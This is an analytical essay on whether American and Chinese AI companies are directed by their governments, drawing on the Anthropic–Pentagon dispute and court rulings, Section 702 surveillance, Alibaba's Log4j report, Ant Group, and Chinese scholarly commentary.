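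About a week later, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of National Defense, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang's reply, in the ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (a statement on keeping humans in charge of military AI), condemned letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and warned of a future like the film *The Terminator*. Jiang criticized the use of AI to seek "absolute military dominance" but did not mention the companies. China Daily (2026) mentioned the companies when it reported the question. In the Chinese edition of the Global Times, Wu (2026), in *国防部:反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权*, left them out and wrote only about the American military.

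PLA newspapers and journals would be a better guide to how Chinese officers see the labs. Their commentary on the 2025 awards is hard to find on the open web, but this gap in the evidence does not suggest that the PLA has ignored the subject.

State newspapers have published a broader argument. *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* (Shi, 2025), an opinion piece in China Daily, describes a network of technology firms, investors, older arms makers and the Pentagon. Shi, who teaches at the Communist Party's school for Zhejiang province, calls Detachment 201 a "symbolic merger" of commercial leadership and military roles. Shi also recalls that federal agencies shaped the early internet and GPS, and presents Silicon Valley's renewed defence work as a return to its roots. But Shi writes that technology firms have more bargaining power than traditional contractors because they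 can adapt products they already sell to civilians. The piece therefore describes two sides that need each other rather than a state giving orders. It appeared three months after the July awards and names Google among the Pentagon's suppliers, but it doesn't mention OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

China Daily has also used an American AI executive's words against the Pentagon. An April 2026 article on autonomous weapons quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the most advanced AI systems are "not reliable enough" for life-or-death decisions. The quotation is useful propaganda, but only if readers accept that Amodei can speak independently of the American government.

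Chinese scholars' views vary more than officials' do. Two academic articles are mostly about American strategy. Liu and Li (2024) write in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of AI in US military strategy, that the Pentagon promotes the "fusion" of military and civilian industry and technology. They use the same Chinese word, *ronghe*, that appears in China's own policy of military-civil fusion. They may be projecting China's system onto the United States, but one shared word is weak evidence of that, and the Pentagon does want commercial technology. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that Washington is bringing AI into its weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. That claim is about the American state's intentions, and its truth doesn't depend on who runs OpenAI.

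Scholars who commented on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 saw a company under pressure. In *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, Jiang Tianjiao, who co-wrote the article on hegemony, warns that Washington is forcing companies to put national security ahead of ethics or face sanctions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University adds that punishing a firm for its safety rules encourages the rest of the industry to put contracts first. Both assume that the companies have preferences of their own and expect the government to weaken them.

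The most careful account is by Zhang Aoran, in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Zhang writes that the United States connects commercial models to military needs, while China relies more on state planning, military-civil fusion and centralized procurement, so the argument does not assume that America is organized like China. Zhang also explains how the Pentagon can gain power over the labs without commanding any of them. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks, and said that using several suppliers would keep it from depending on one. Zhang points out that this also makes it harder for any single company to enforce its own limits on use, because the military can turn to another.

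Zhang's argument is better than most claims of control because it does not depend on secret orders. A customer with many suppliers can get what it wants by choosing among them. But this leverage gives the Pentagon power over the terms of military sales and very little over the rest of a lab's business.

The published Chinese sources mostly say that Washington recruits, pressures or exploits the labs, and seldom say that the labs are organs of the state. Mirror imaging was some reason to expect Chinese analysts to overestimate the Pentagon's control, but these sources support that only modestly. The sample is small, though, and several of the sources were written for foreign readers. Officials may write something quite different for their superiors in Beijing.

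### American compulsion and the Snowden precedent

A Chinese analyst could make a stronger case from American law than from the contracts. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. The president can use it without a war or a formal mobilization, so in that respect it goes further than China's mobilization law. During the 2026 dispute, the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026) listed use of the Act among the possible consequences for Anthropic, as a way to give the military broader authority over the company's products "even if the company doesn't approve". In a public ultimatum that week, the Pentagon's spokesman did not mention the Act but threatened to end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk.

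It is far from clear whether the act could force a lab to remove its safeguards. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and requiring a company to fill government orders first is different from requiring it to redesign its product. Still, neither an American company nor a Chinese planner can safely assume that the company is free to refuse every military order.

The analyst can point to surveillance law as a case in which the state used its power. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's programmes. One programme, PRISM, collected emails and other data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and several other American companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers and said they complied only with lawful orders. The government ran PRISM under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act,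 a 2008 provision that let it order American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the general procedures but not each target, and the companies had to keep the orders secret.

Moolenaar's "no choice" complaint about Alibaba would have applied almost as well to Google in 2013, at least for its foreign customers. Yahoo did challenge similar orders under an earlier law in the surveillance court, but it lost and complied. The public did not learn that Yahoo had brought the case until Snowden's disclosures. As with China's intelligence law, secrecy made the companies' reassurances hard to assess at the time.

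This argument leads easily to a charge of hypocrisy, that Washington condemns China for obtaining data from private companies and drawing on them for military technology while doing both itself. Asia Times makes the point about military technology in discussing the June 2026 listings, noting that both powers increasingly depend on private innovation for military advantage.

The charge has force against the American list, because if Alibaba counts as a military company for its ties to the state, the same standard ought not to make OpenAI one too. But Washington could fix the inconsistency either by accepting the label for OpenAI or by removing it from Alibaba, and the charge doesn't show which would be accurate. The Snowden documents are strong evidence that the American state could get at company data, but they don't show that the NSA decided what Google built.

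### The American reply

Americans usually answer that their companies work for the military under contracts they are free to decline. Bowne's doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), supports this. Bowne notes that some AI firms choose to work with the Pentagon and others stay away. After surveying and interviewing business leaders at AI firms, Bowne finds that the industry sees the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its slow and unfamiliar purchasing rules. The thesis recommends ways for the Pentagon to become a better buyer, advice it would need less if it could simply command these firms.

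This distinguishes the two countries less than it seems to, because China also courts private suppliers. Governments generally prefer willing suppliers and may keep compulsion in reserve, so an analyst can learn little from courtship about what a government will do when a supplier refuses.

Courts are a better answer. In August 2026 a federal judge overturned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the contract papers became public only through a lawsuit. Writing before that ruling, Zhang lists the courts, Congress and procurement rules as three American channels of oversight. Zhang also cautions, fairly, that judges mostly examine companies' rights and official procedures and see little of how the military uses a model.

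Public criticism has also had some effect. After OpenAI made a classified deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, critics objected that it still left room for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that within days the two sides had agreed to adjust the contract, though they had not yet signed the new language. Public anger in the United States had led them to agree to new terms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Pentagon dictates what the lab does.

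But the public sees less than this reply implies. The CDAO used a type of agreement that falls outside the usual federal purchasing rules, and Poulson notes that such agreements don't appear on the government's main spending website. Senator Warren's office complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI deals.

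The reply that American companies are free to decline government contracts is weakest on surveillance, because under Section 702 the companies were complying with orders. The court that supervised the PRISM programme met in secret. The public learned about the programme when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and the United States charged him under the Espionage Act for doing so.

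## The case that both sides overstate state direction

Two views reject both the American and the Chinese reading. One is that AI companies in both countries mostly want profit, prestige and survival, and that the rival government mistakes what they do for a state strategy. The other is that the two systems are converging, because both militaries now depend on AI from private companies, so each government accuses the other of something it does itself.

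### Companies with something to sell

The best evidence for the commercial view is how American companies talk about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker story about Sam Altman of OpenAI. At a 2017 meeting with US intelligence officials, Altman warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would match people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

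OpenAI's later lobbying followed a similar pattern. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The comments fit a company asking for things it would want anyway at least as well as they fit one that has joined a national campaign, though a Chinese analyst could read them as proof of the second.

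Americans sometimes provide the strongest quotations for the Chinese case that U.S. technology companies are arms of the state. The AI Now Institute quotes a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, that called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". An officer in Beijing might read this as an admission that the platforms serve the American government. The institute says the same argument is used to resist regulation of the platforms and to win state support for them.

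The companies also disagree about China in ways that match their business interests. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, calls export controls on them "misguided". Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs that would use those chips, wants tighter controls. Both may be sincere, but if the government were directing them, they would probably not be lobbying against each other over its main policy towards China. Washington restricted chip sales in 2022 but has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

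In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take that loosening as a sign that even the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. They see even less sign of a race in China, which does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it means to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues write that some of those actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow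 interest exaggerated foreign dangers.

These sources are less independent than they look. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's solo one. The sources also dispute a narrower claim than state direction in general, namely that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Alibaba could supply the PLA regularly even if no such race were under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh also sees some basis for the fear behind the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that the leader in AI could at some point turn its lead into a lasting global advantage.

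The commercial view has less evidence behind it for China than for the United States. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the new five-year plan includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for general AI. Yet the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI. The state's main plan leaves out that ambition, so the companies are probably setting some goals for themselves.

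But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Transformer also quotes, says that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI partly because of "Beijing's policy focus". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that officials and companies in both countries use talk of national security to fend off regulation, which fits the view that companies act for commercial reasons. But it also cites evidence of stronger state direction from the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards AI and driverless cars. If Zhang is right, Alibaba may well invest in AI to make money, but the state has made its older ways of making money less attractive.

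A profit motive doesn't rule out state direction, but it does count against the stronger claim that a company's products show what its government ordered. The evidence against that claim is good for the United States and suggestive for China.

### Why ownership is a poor guide

Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that ownership is a misleading measure of Beijing's influence over a company, because the Chinese state controls its own companies less than its shareholding suggests, and private companies more.

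Their best example of weak control concerns property. In March 2010, the agency that holds the central government's companies ordered 78 of them to leave real estate, which was not their main business. The government badly wanted to restrain soaring housing prices. By December 2012, fewer than a quarter had complied, and many had expanded their property holdings. The agency also planned to move about two dozen smaller companies into a new holding company, but they resisted, and a year after its founding the holding company had acquired only one.

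Milhaupt and Zheng looked up the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies and found that 95 had been members of central or local state or party bodies, such as the people's congresses. The same was true of the founders or controllers of eight of the ten largest internet companies. Private companies also receive state subsidies. The carmaker Geely, for example, received $141 million in 2011, equal to more than half its net profit that year.

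Milhaupt and Zheng attribute these figures to what they call state capture, in which large companies of every kind prosper by getting close to officials and obtaining favours, though an American official could cite the same figures as proof of state control. Banks, regulators and would-be competitors take a founder's seat in a congress with little real power as a sign that the founder has friends in government. On this account, companies use the state at least as much as it uses them. But if 95 founders in 100 have such a connection, it cannot be used to identify the few who would help the PLA.

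The study also describes a lawsuit that makes companies' own testimony look unreliable. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C producers for fixing prices, the producers replied that they had acted under the Chinese government's authority, exercised by the trade association that reviewed their export prices. Alibaba, by contrast, claims to be independent of the state in its suit against the Pentagon. Both accounts served the companies' legal interests, and both could be true because they concern different companies and decisions.

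Milhaupt and Zheng treat blurred ownership as something that also occurs outside China. In 2009 the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold bailout money, and then took a 60 percent stake in the company. Washington could do this because General Motors was close to collapse and needed the money. No leading AI lab has needed Pentagon money to survive, so the case shows that the American state can take control of a private company but is weak evidence of how easily it could take control of OpenAI.

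Most of the study's evidence dates from 2013, when Xi Jinping had only just taken power, or earlier. Its examples of open foot-dragging may therefore be out of date.

### Two militaries that need private AI

The convergence view, which Asia Times put forward in June 2026, does not depend on any claim about motives. The American side of it is well documented. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. In the war with Iran, a targeting system that included Claude helped American forces identify and strike 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

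For China, Asia Times relies on the White House memo about Alibaba and on a 2019 report in which the research firm Radarlock said the carmaker BYD shared technology and data with state defence groups. This evidence is weaker, and Alibaba denies the allegations. The Georgetown study of PLA contracts supports the argument better, because it found that private-looking suppliers won a substantial share of published AI contracts.

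Together, this evidence shows that private companies supply both militaries, though not that every company on the Section 1260H list does. The argument is therefore not grounds for dismissing either reading, because it confirms the first half of each, that private companies supply the military.

Convergence in what the two militaries buy also does not establish that their governments have equal control over AI companies. An army that depends on a private supplier is in a weak bargaining position unless its government can compel the supplier to continue. Two armies could depend equally on private AI while one can give its suppliers orders and the other has to negotiate with them.

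### How the party made its companies look dangerous

*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) explains why foreigners might come to fear Chinese companies that had no hostile plans. It applies the security dilemma, an idea scholars normally use for weapons, to companies. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their responses leave the first state less safe too.

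The argument begins with the Chinese Communist Party's fears. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 exposed China's dependence on exports, and unrest at home and the Arab Spring abroad made its leaders anxious about their hold on power. After the Snowden disclosures, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering warned that nearly 80 percent of the country's backbone network equipment came from Cisco, an American company, and that this made surveillance like PRISM easier. China set up a central cyberspace commission in February 2014, then passed a series of security laws that required companies to help the authorities.

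The Chinese warning about Cisco was an early version of the judgment American officials now make about Alibaba. It is a claim about access, and it could be true even if Cisco never agreed to anything.

The party also moved further into companies. By 2018, 73 percent of non-state firms had party cells, under a rule that officials had long enforced lightly. During the 2015 stock market crash, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion renminbi of shares to stop the fall and came to hold stakes in half of all listed companies. Pearson and colleagues call the result party-state capitalism, in which the party puts risk management and its political control over companies ahead of rapid growth.

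Most of this was defensive and aimed at risks inside China. Foreign governments could not easily see this, because the same changes made it harder to tell where the state ended and a company began. In three years the European Commission went from describing Chinese firms' business in Europe as a mutual benefit to treating it as a serious security liability. The United States and others tightened their reviews of Chinese investment and restricted leading Chinese companies, which gave the party new reasons to feel insecure.

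On this account, a company's intentions hardly matter. Alibaba could be run entirely for profit and still become a security problem for Washington, because the party has gained new means of using it. Pearson and colleagues write that others have seen these changes, "sometimes accurately", as adding companies to China's security resources. They explain how a false alarm could arise, but they don't show that the alarm about any particular company is false. They also limit their argument to large companies in strategic industries, which describes the leading AI developers well.

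Some of their evidence suggests that obedience alone does not show state control. They list dozens of foreign companies that apologized to China for political offences. Mercedes-Benz apologized in 2018 for quoting the Dalai Lama on Instagram because it wanted to keep selling cars there, and nobody concludes that it is an arm of the Chinese state. A Chinese company that repeats the party's slogans may also just be protecting its business.

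### Whether the symmetry is itself a mistake

China hawks reasonably reply that treating the two cases as alike is mirror imaging. In their view, describing Alibaba and OpenAI as two profit-seeking companies that each have military customers wrongly assumes that a Chinese company works like an American one.

They can point first to the courts. A federal judge overturned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, whereas large private companies in China have relatively few protections against state intervention, as Pearson and colleagues note. The risks of public criticism also differ. The property magnate Ren Zhiqiang called Xi a clown and attacked the handling of Covid-19, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption. That November, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, days before it was due. An American executive who criticizes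 the Pentagon may lose a contract. Finally, an American lab can leave the defence market and rely on its other customers. A Chinese company has no other home market, and Milhaupt and Zheng describe its choice as growing close to the state or risking being pushed to the margins.

ProMarket observes that democracies such as Brazil, India and Norway have some features of state capitalism, but that China increasingly organizes its economy to keep the party dominant. Norwegian and Chinese state shareholdings may look identical in company accounts but give the two governments very different power over managers.

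The hawks are right that the two governments do not have equal control over companies, and that it is a mistake to infer equal control from similar contracts. Surveillance is the main exception, because American companies could not simply decline Section 702 orders either.

However, their reply does not show that American officials judge Chinese companies correctly, because both sides can exaggerate even if the two systems differ. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing would get its way in eight out of ten disputes with an AI company and Washington in three. An American analyst who assumed that Beijing would win all ten would be wrong, but by much less than a Chinese analyst who assumed the same of Washington.

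The differences in courts and press also distort how much resistance outsiders see. An American company that resists its government may sue, and newspapers will report it. A Chinese company may resist more quietly, as most of the 78 state companies did when they stayed in the property business after being ordered to leave. The rarity of open refusals in China is therefore weaker evidence of obedience than it seems.

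Five factual questions divide these positions:

- **Refusal.** Can a company turn down its government and stay in business? The hawks expect a clear difference between the two countries, and the convergence view would be much stronger if there were little.
- **Supply.** Do the companies that build the best models do much of the military work, or do less famous contractors do it? Both national readings assume that the famous names matter most.
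- **Evidence of ties.** Which connections would be rare in a company that the state did not direct? Party cells and seats in congresses are too common to help much.
- **The direction of frontier work.** Do the leading labs build what their governments have planned, or what investors and customers will pay for?
- **The effects of acting on the belief.** Does treating a company as an arm of its state push it closer to that state? Pearson and colleagues describe a spiral of this kind, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could draw China into one.

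## Can a company refuse its government?

Disagreements between a company and its government show most clearly who is in charge. The best-documented one in AI is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the court rulings on it quote their private negotiations. Nothing comparable is public about a Chinese AI model, but Alibaba, its finance affiliate Ant Group and their rival Tencent have clashed with Chinese regulators over other matters.

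### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

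In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

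The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) later argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

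On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needs it.

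Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a risk under two separate laws.

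### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two suits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), Lin wrote that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude, so the question was whether the government had broken the law by going further. Lin's accompanying order (2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to other providers.

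The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

The final rulings followed the same pattern. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the separate designation before it. Lin's judgment therefore removed only one of Anthropic's two designations, and American courts provide weaker evidence against the Chinese reading than that judgment alone suggests.

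The two courts disagreed less about the law than their results suggest. Lin applied a statute about sabotage by "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit applied a broader 2018 statute, which the majority read as covering anyone who manipulates a product in a way that denies its function, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

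Lin and the majority disagreed about the government's motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its public advocacy. This finding is better for the government legally, but worse for anyone hoping that American companies can refuse, because it means the refusal itself was enough. If Lin is right, a company that refuses quietly may be safe.

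The fear of sabotage had little evidence behind it. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. That is a fair point about depending on a supplier, but it applies to every AI lab. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

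Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the military was still moving that work. According to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. iNews24 added that the Pentagon had missed an end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reported that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact. Sankar is not a neutral source, because Palantir supplies the system that used Claude and he is an Army Reserve officer.

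On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, given its record of reversing panels that sided with the executive. As of early December 2026, the remaining designation is still in force and Anthropic is shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

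### Independence or coercion?

An American who believes the labs are independent can say that Anthropic refused the defence secretary and never backed down. The Pentagon did not use the Defense Production Act, and it eventually bought from someone else, as a dissatisfied customer might. A Chinese analyst can describe the same events as coercion. The president threatened criminal consequences, the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and the military ended up with suppliers that accepted its terms.

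Both accounts are accurate. The Pentagon could not control Anthropic, but it had the leverage over the industry that Zhang Aoran described, because it could turn to competitors. Hegseth had told Amodei at the February meeting that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI announced a classified agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI ruled out the same two uses but tied those limits largely to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even where the law allowed the use. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He is a competitor, but his criticism does identify the difference between the two companies' terms. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials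 to put similar language into every AI services contract, so later suppliers had little room to bargain.

OpenAI may nevertheless have more practical control over its model than Anthropic had, because it kept charge of the safety filters, while Anthropic had handed over a model it could no longer alter. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that a supplier would interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. It seems to have objected mainly to a company forbidding uses that the law allows.

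Refusing may also have become riskier since February. When Amodei refused, the government had never used this kind of designation against an American company. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated too. In a brief supporting Anthropic's petition, which Vincent reported on in DefenseScoop in October 2026, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". Their point doesn't depend on sympathy for Anthropic. The company's refusal is good evidence that an American lab could say no in February 2026, but weaker evidence that the next lab could.

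### Alibaba, Ant and the credit data

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a single line of text. The engineer reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of it from someone else about two weeks later. In December, the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a cyber-threat information-sharing partnership.

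Alibaba Cloud probably did not intend this as a refusal. Security researchers normally tell the maintainers first, and the company said afterwards that it had not realized how serious the flaw was. It seems to have followed this international practice without thinking about the ministry, which is some evidence against the idea that Beijing directs its daily work. The penalty was also mild, but it made clear to every Chinese security team that it should notify the ministry next time, so Alibaba's conduct in 2021 is a poor guide to its conduct now. The White House memo alleging that Alibaba staff passed software flaws to the PLA dates from 2025.

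Ant Group's case was a much harsher display of state power. In October 2020, Jack Ma gave a speech criticizing financial regulation and accusing Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality. Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest initial public offering up to then. Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives on November 2, and the offering was halted the next day. Ant later restructured under central bank supervision, and Ma gave up control in 2023.

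Ant had not refused an order either, and its regulators had some ordinary reasons to act. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all of the risk, which might have worried an American regulator too. The speed of the response stands out, because officials had already approved the share sale and reversed themselves within days of a speech.

The clearest case of Chinese companies refusing their government concerns credit data. In 2018, the central bank backed a new credit-scoring company, Baihang, and wanted the big platforms to contribute their customers' borrowing records. Affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent each owned 8 percent of Baihang, but the Financial Times reported in 2019 that both companies were refusing to hand over their loan data, which was among their most valuable assets. They seem to have suffered no serious penalty at the time.

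That changed after the share sale collapsed. In September 2021, Ant's consumer lending service, Huabei, said it was sending loan records to the central bank's credit database, and that customers who objected would lose access to the service. So a large Chinese company could withhold data from the central bank for years, but not once the leadership had turned against it. The claim by some American officials that Chinese companies have "no choice" is wrong about the years before the collapse and close to right about the period after it. But this dispute did not involve the PLA, which a company might be less willing to resist than a credit bureau.

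### Who hears about a flaw first

China's rules on software flaws took effect in September 2021, two months before the Log4j discovery. Companies that make network products must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations, except the product's maker. Alibaba's message to Apache fell within that exception. The 48-hour duty may not have applied to Alibaba, since it used Log4j but did not make it.

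The duty to report flaws within two days gives the state access to them when they are most useful to an attacker, since few companies can fix a serious flaw that quickly. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares these reports with other government bodies, some of them connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. A Chinese company that obeys the rule may be helping Chinese hackers without knowing it or wanting to.

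The United States has no general rule like this, but its two leading labs still told the government about a discovery before telling the public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they say there is no immediate threat to the public. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid after the US government briefed it.

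A Chinese official could reasonably find this alarming. The National Security Agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Whatever the labs intended, US officials had time to consider both options before Chinese officials knew the issue existed.

The labs had good reasons that did not depend on a government order. No single maintainer can fix a weakness in a widely used algorithm, and governments set many of the standards that everyone else follows. Anthropic has also published such work when the danger was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected systems in use.

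The December disclosure is good evidence that government has access to both labs, but almost no evidence that it controls them. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it gave Washington early warning of a discovery with obvious intelligence value. A company can refuse to allow certain government uses of its product and still volunteer information the government would badly want.

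### When states can control companies

*Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), by the political scientist William Norris, examines when Beijing can get companies to serve its strategic goals, using cases such as state oil companies abroad and sovereign wealth funds. Norris argues that control depends on five conditions: whether the company's goals fit the state's, whether the state is united, how the market is structured, how directly the company answers to the state, and how the two sides' resources compare. Control can therefore vary from case to case within one country. Norris wrote about China, but an analyst could also apply these conditions to the Pentagon.

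When a company and its government want the same thing, it is hard to tell whether the government controls the company. Anthropic supported the military for more than a year and objected to only two uses, so until late 2025 an observer in Beijing could easily have mistaken agreement for obedience. Alibaba and the industry ministry both wanted the Log4j flaw fixed and differed only over who should be told first. Interests conflicted more clearly over loan data, because giving it up would have helped Alibaba's and Tencent's competitors.

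Whether a company can refuse its government depends a good deal on how united that government is. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letters, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The American state was never united enough to isolate Anthropic. The Chinese state was also divided over Ant at first, with one set of officials approving the share sale while another drafted stricter lending rules. It united within days, reportedly after Xi Jinping intervened personally. It is hard to think of an American official who could have ended the quarrel over Anthropic so quickly.

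Competition helped the Pentagon because it could replace Claude with other models. China's central bank could not replace Alibaba and Tencent, which held records that nobody else could supply. This suggests that, in either country, a government has more leverage over an AI lab with close rivals than over one that is far ahead.

The biggest difference is in how companies answer to the state. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, while Chinese financial regulators could decide whether Ant stayed in business. With his order to contractors, Hegseth tried to turn a customer's power into something more like a regulator's by cutting Anthropic off from thousands of private firms. Lin found no legal basis for the order, and the government's lawyers had conceded in March that contractors would not lose military work for using Claude in other work.

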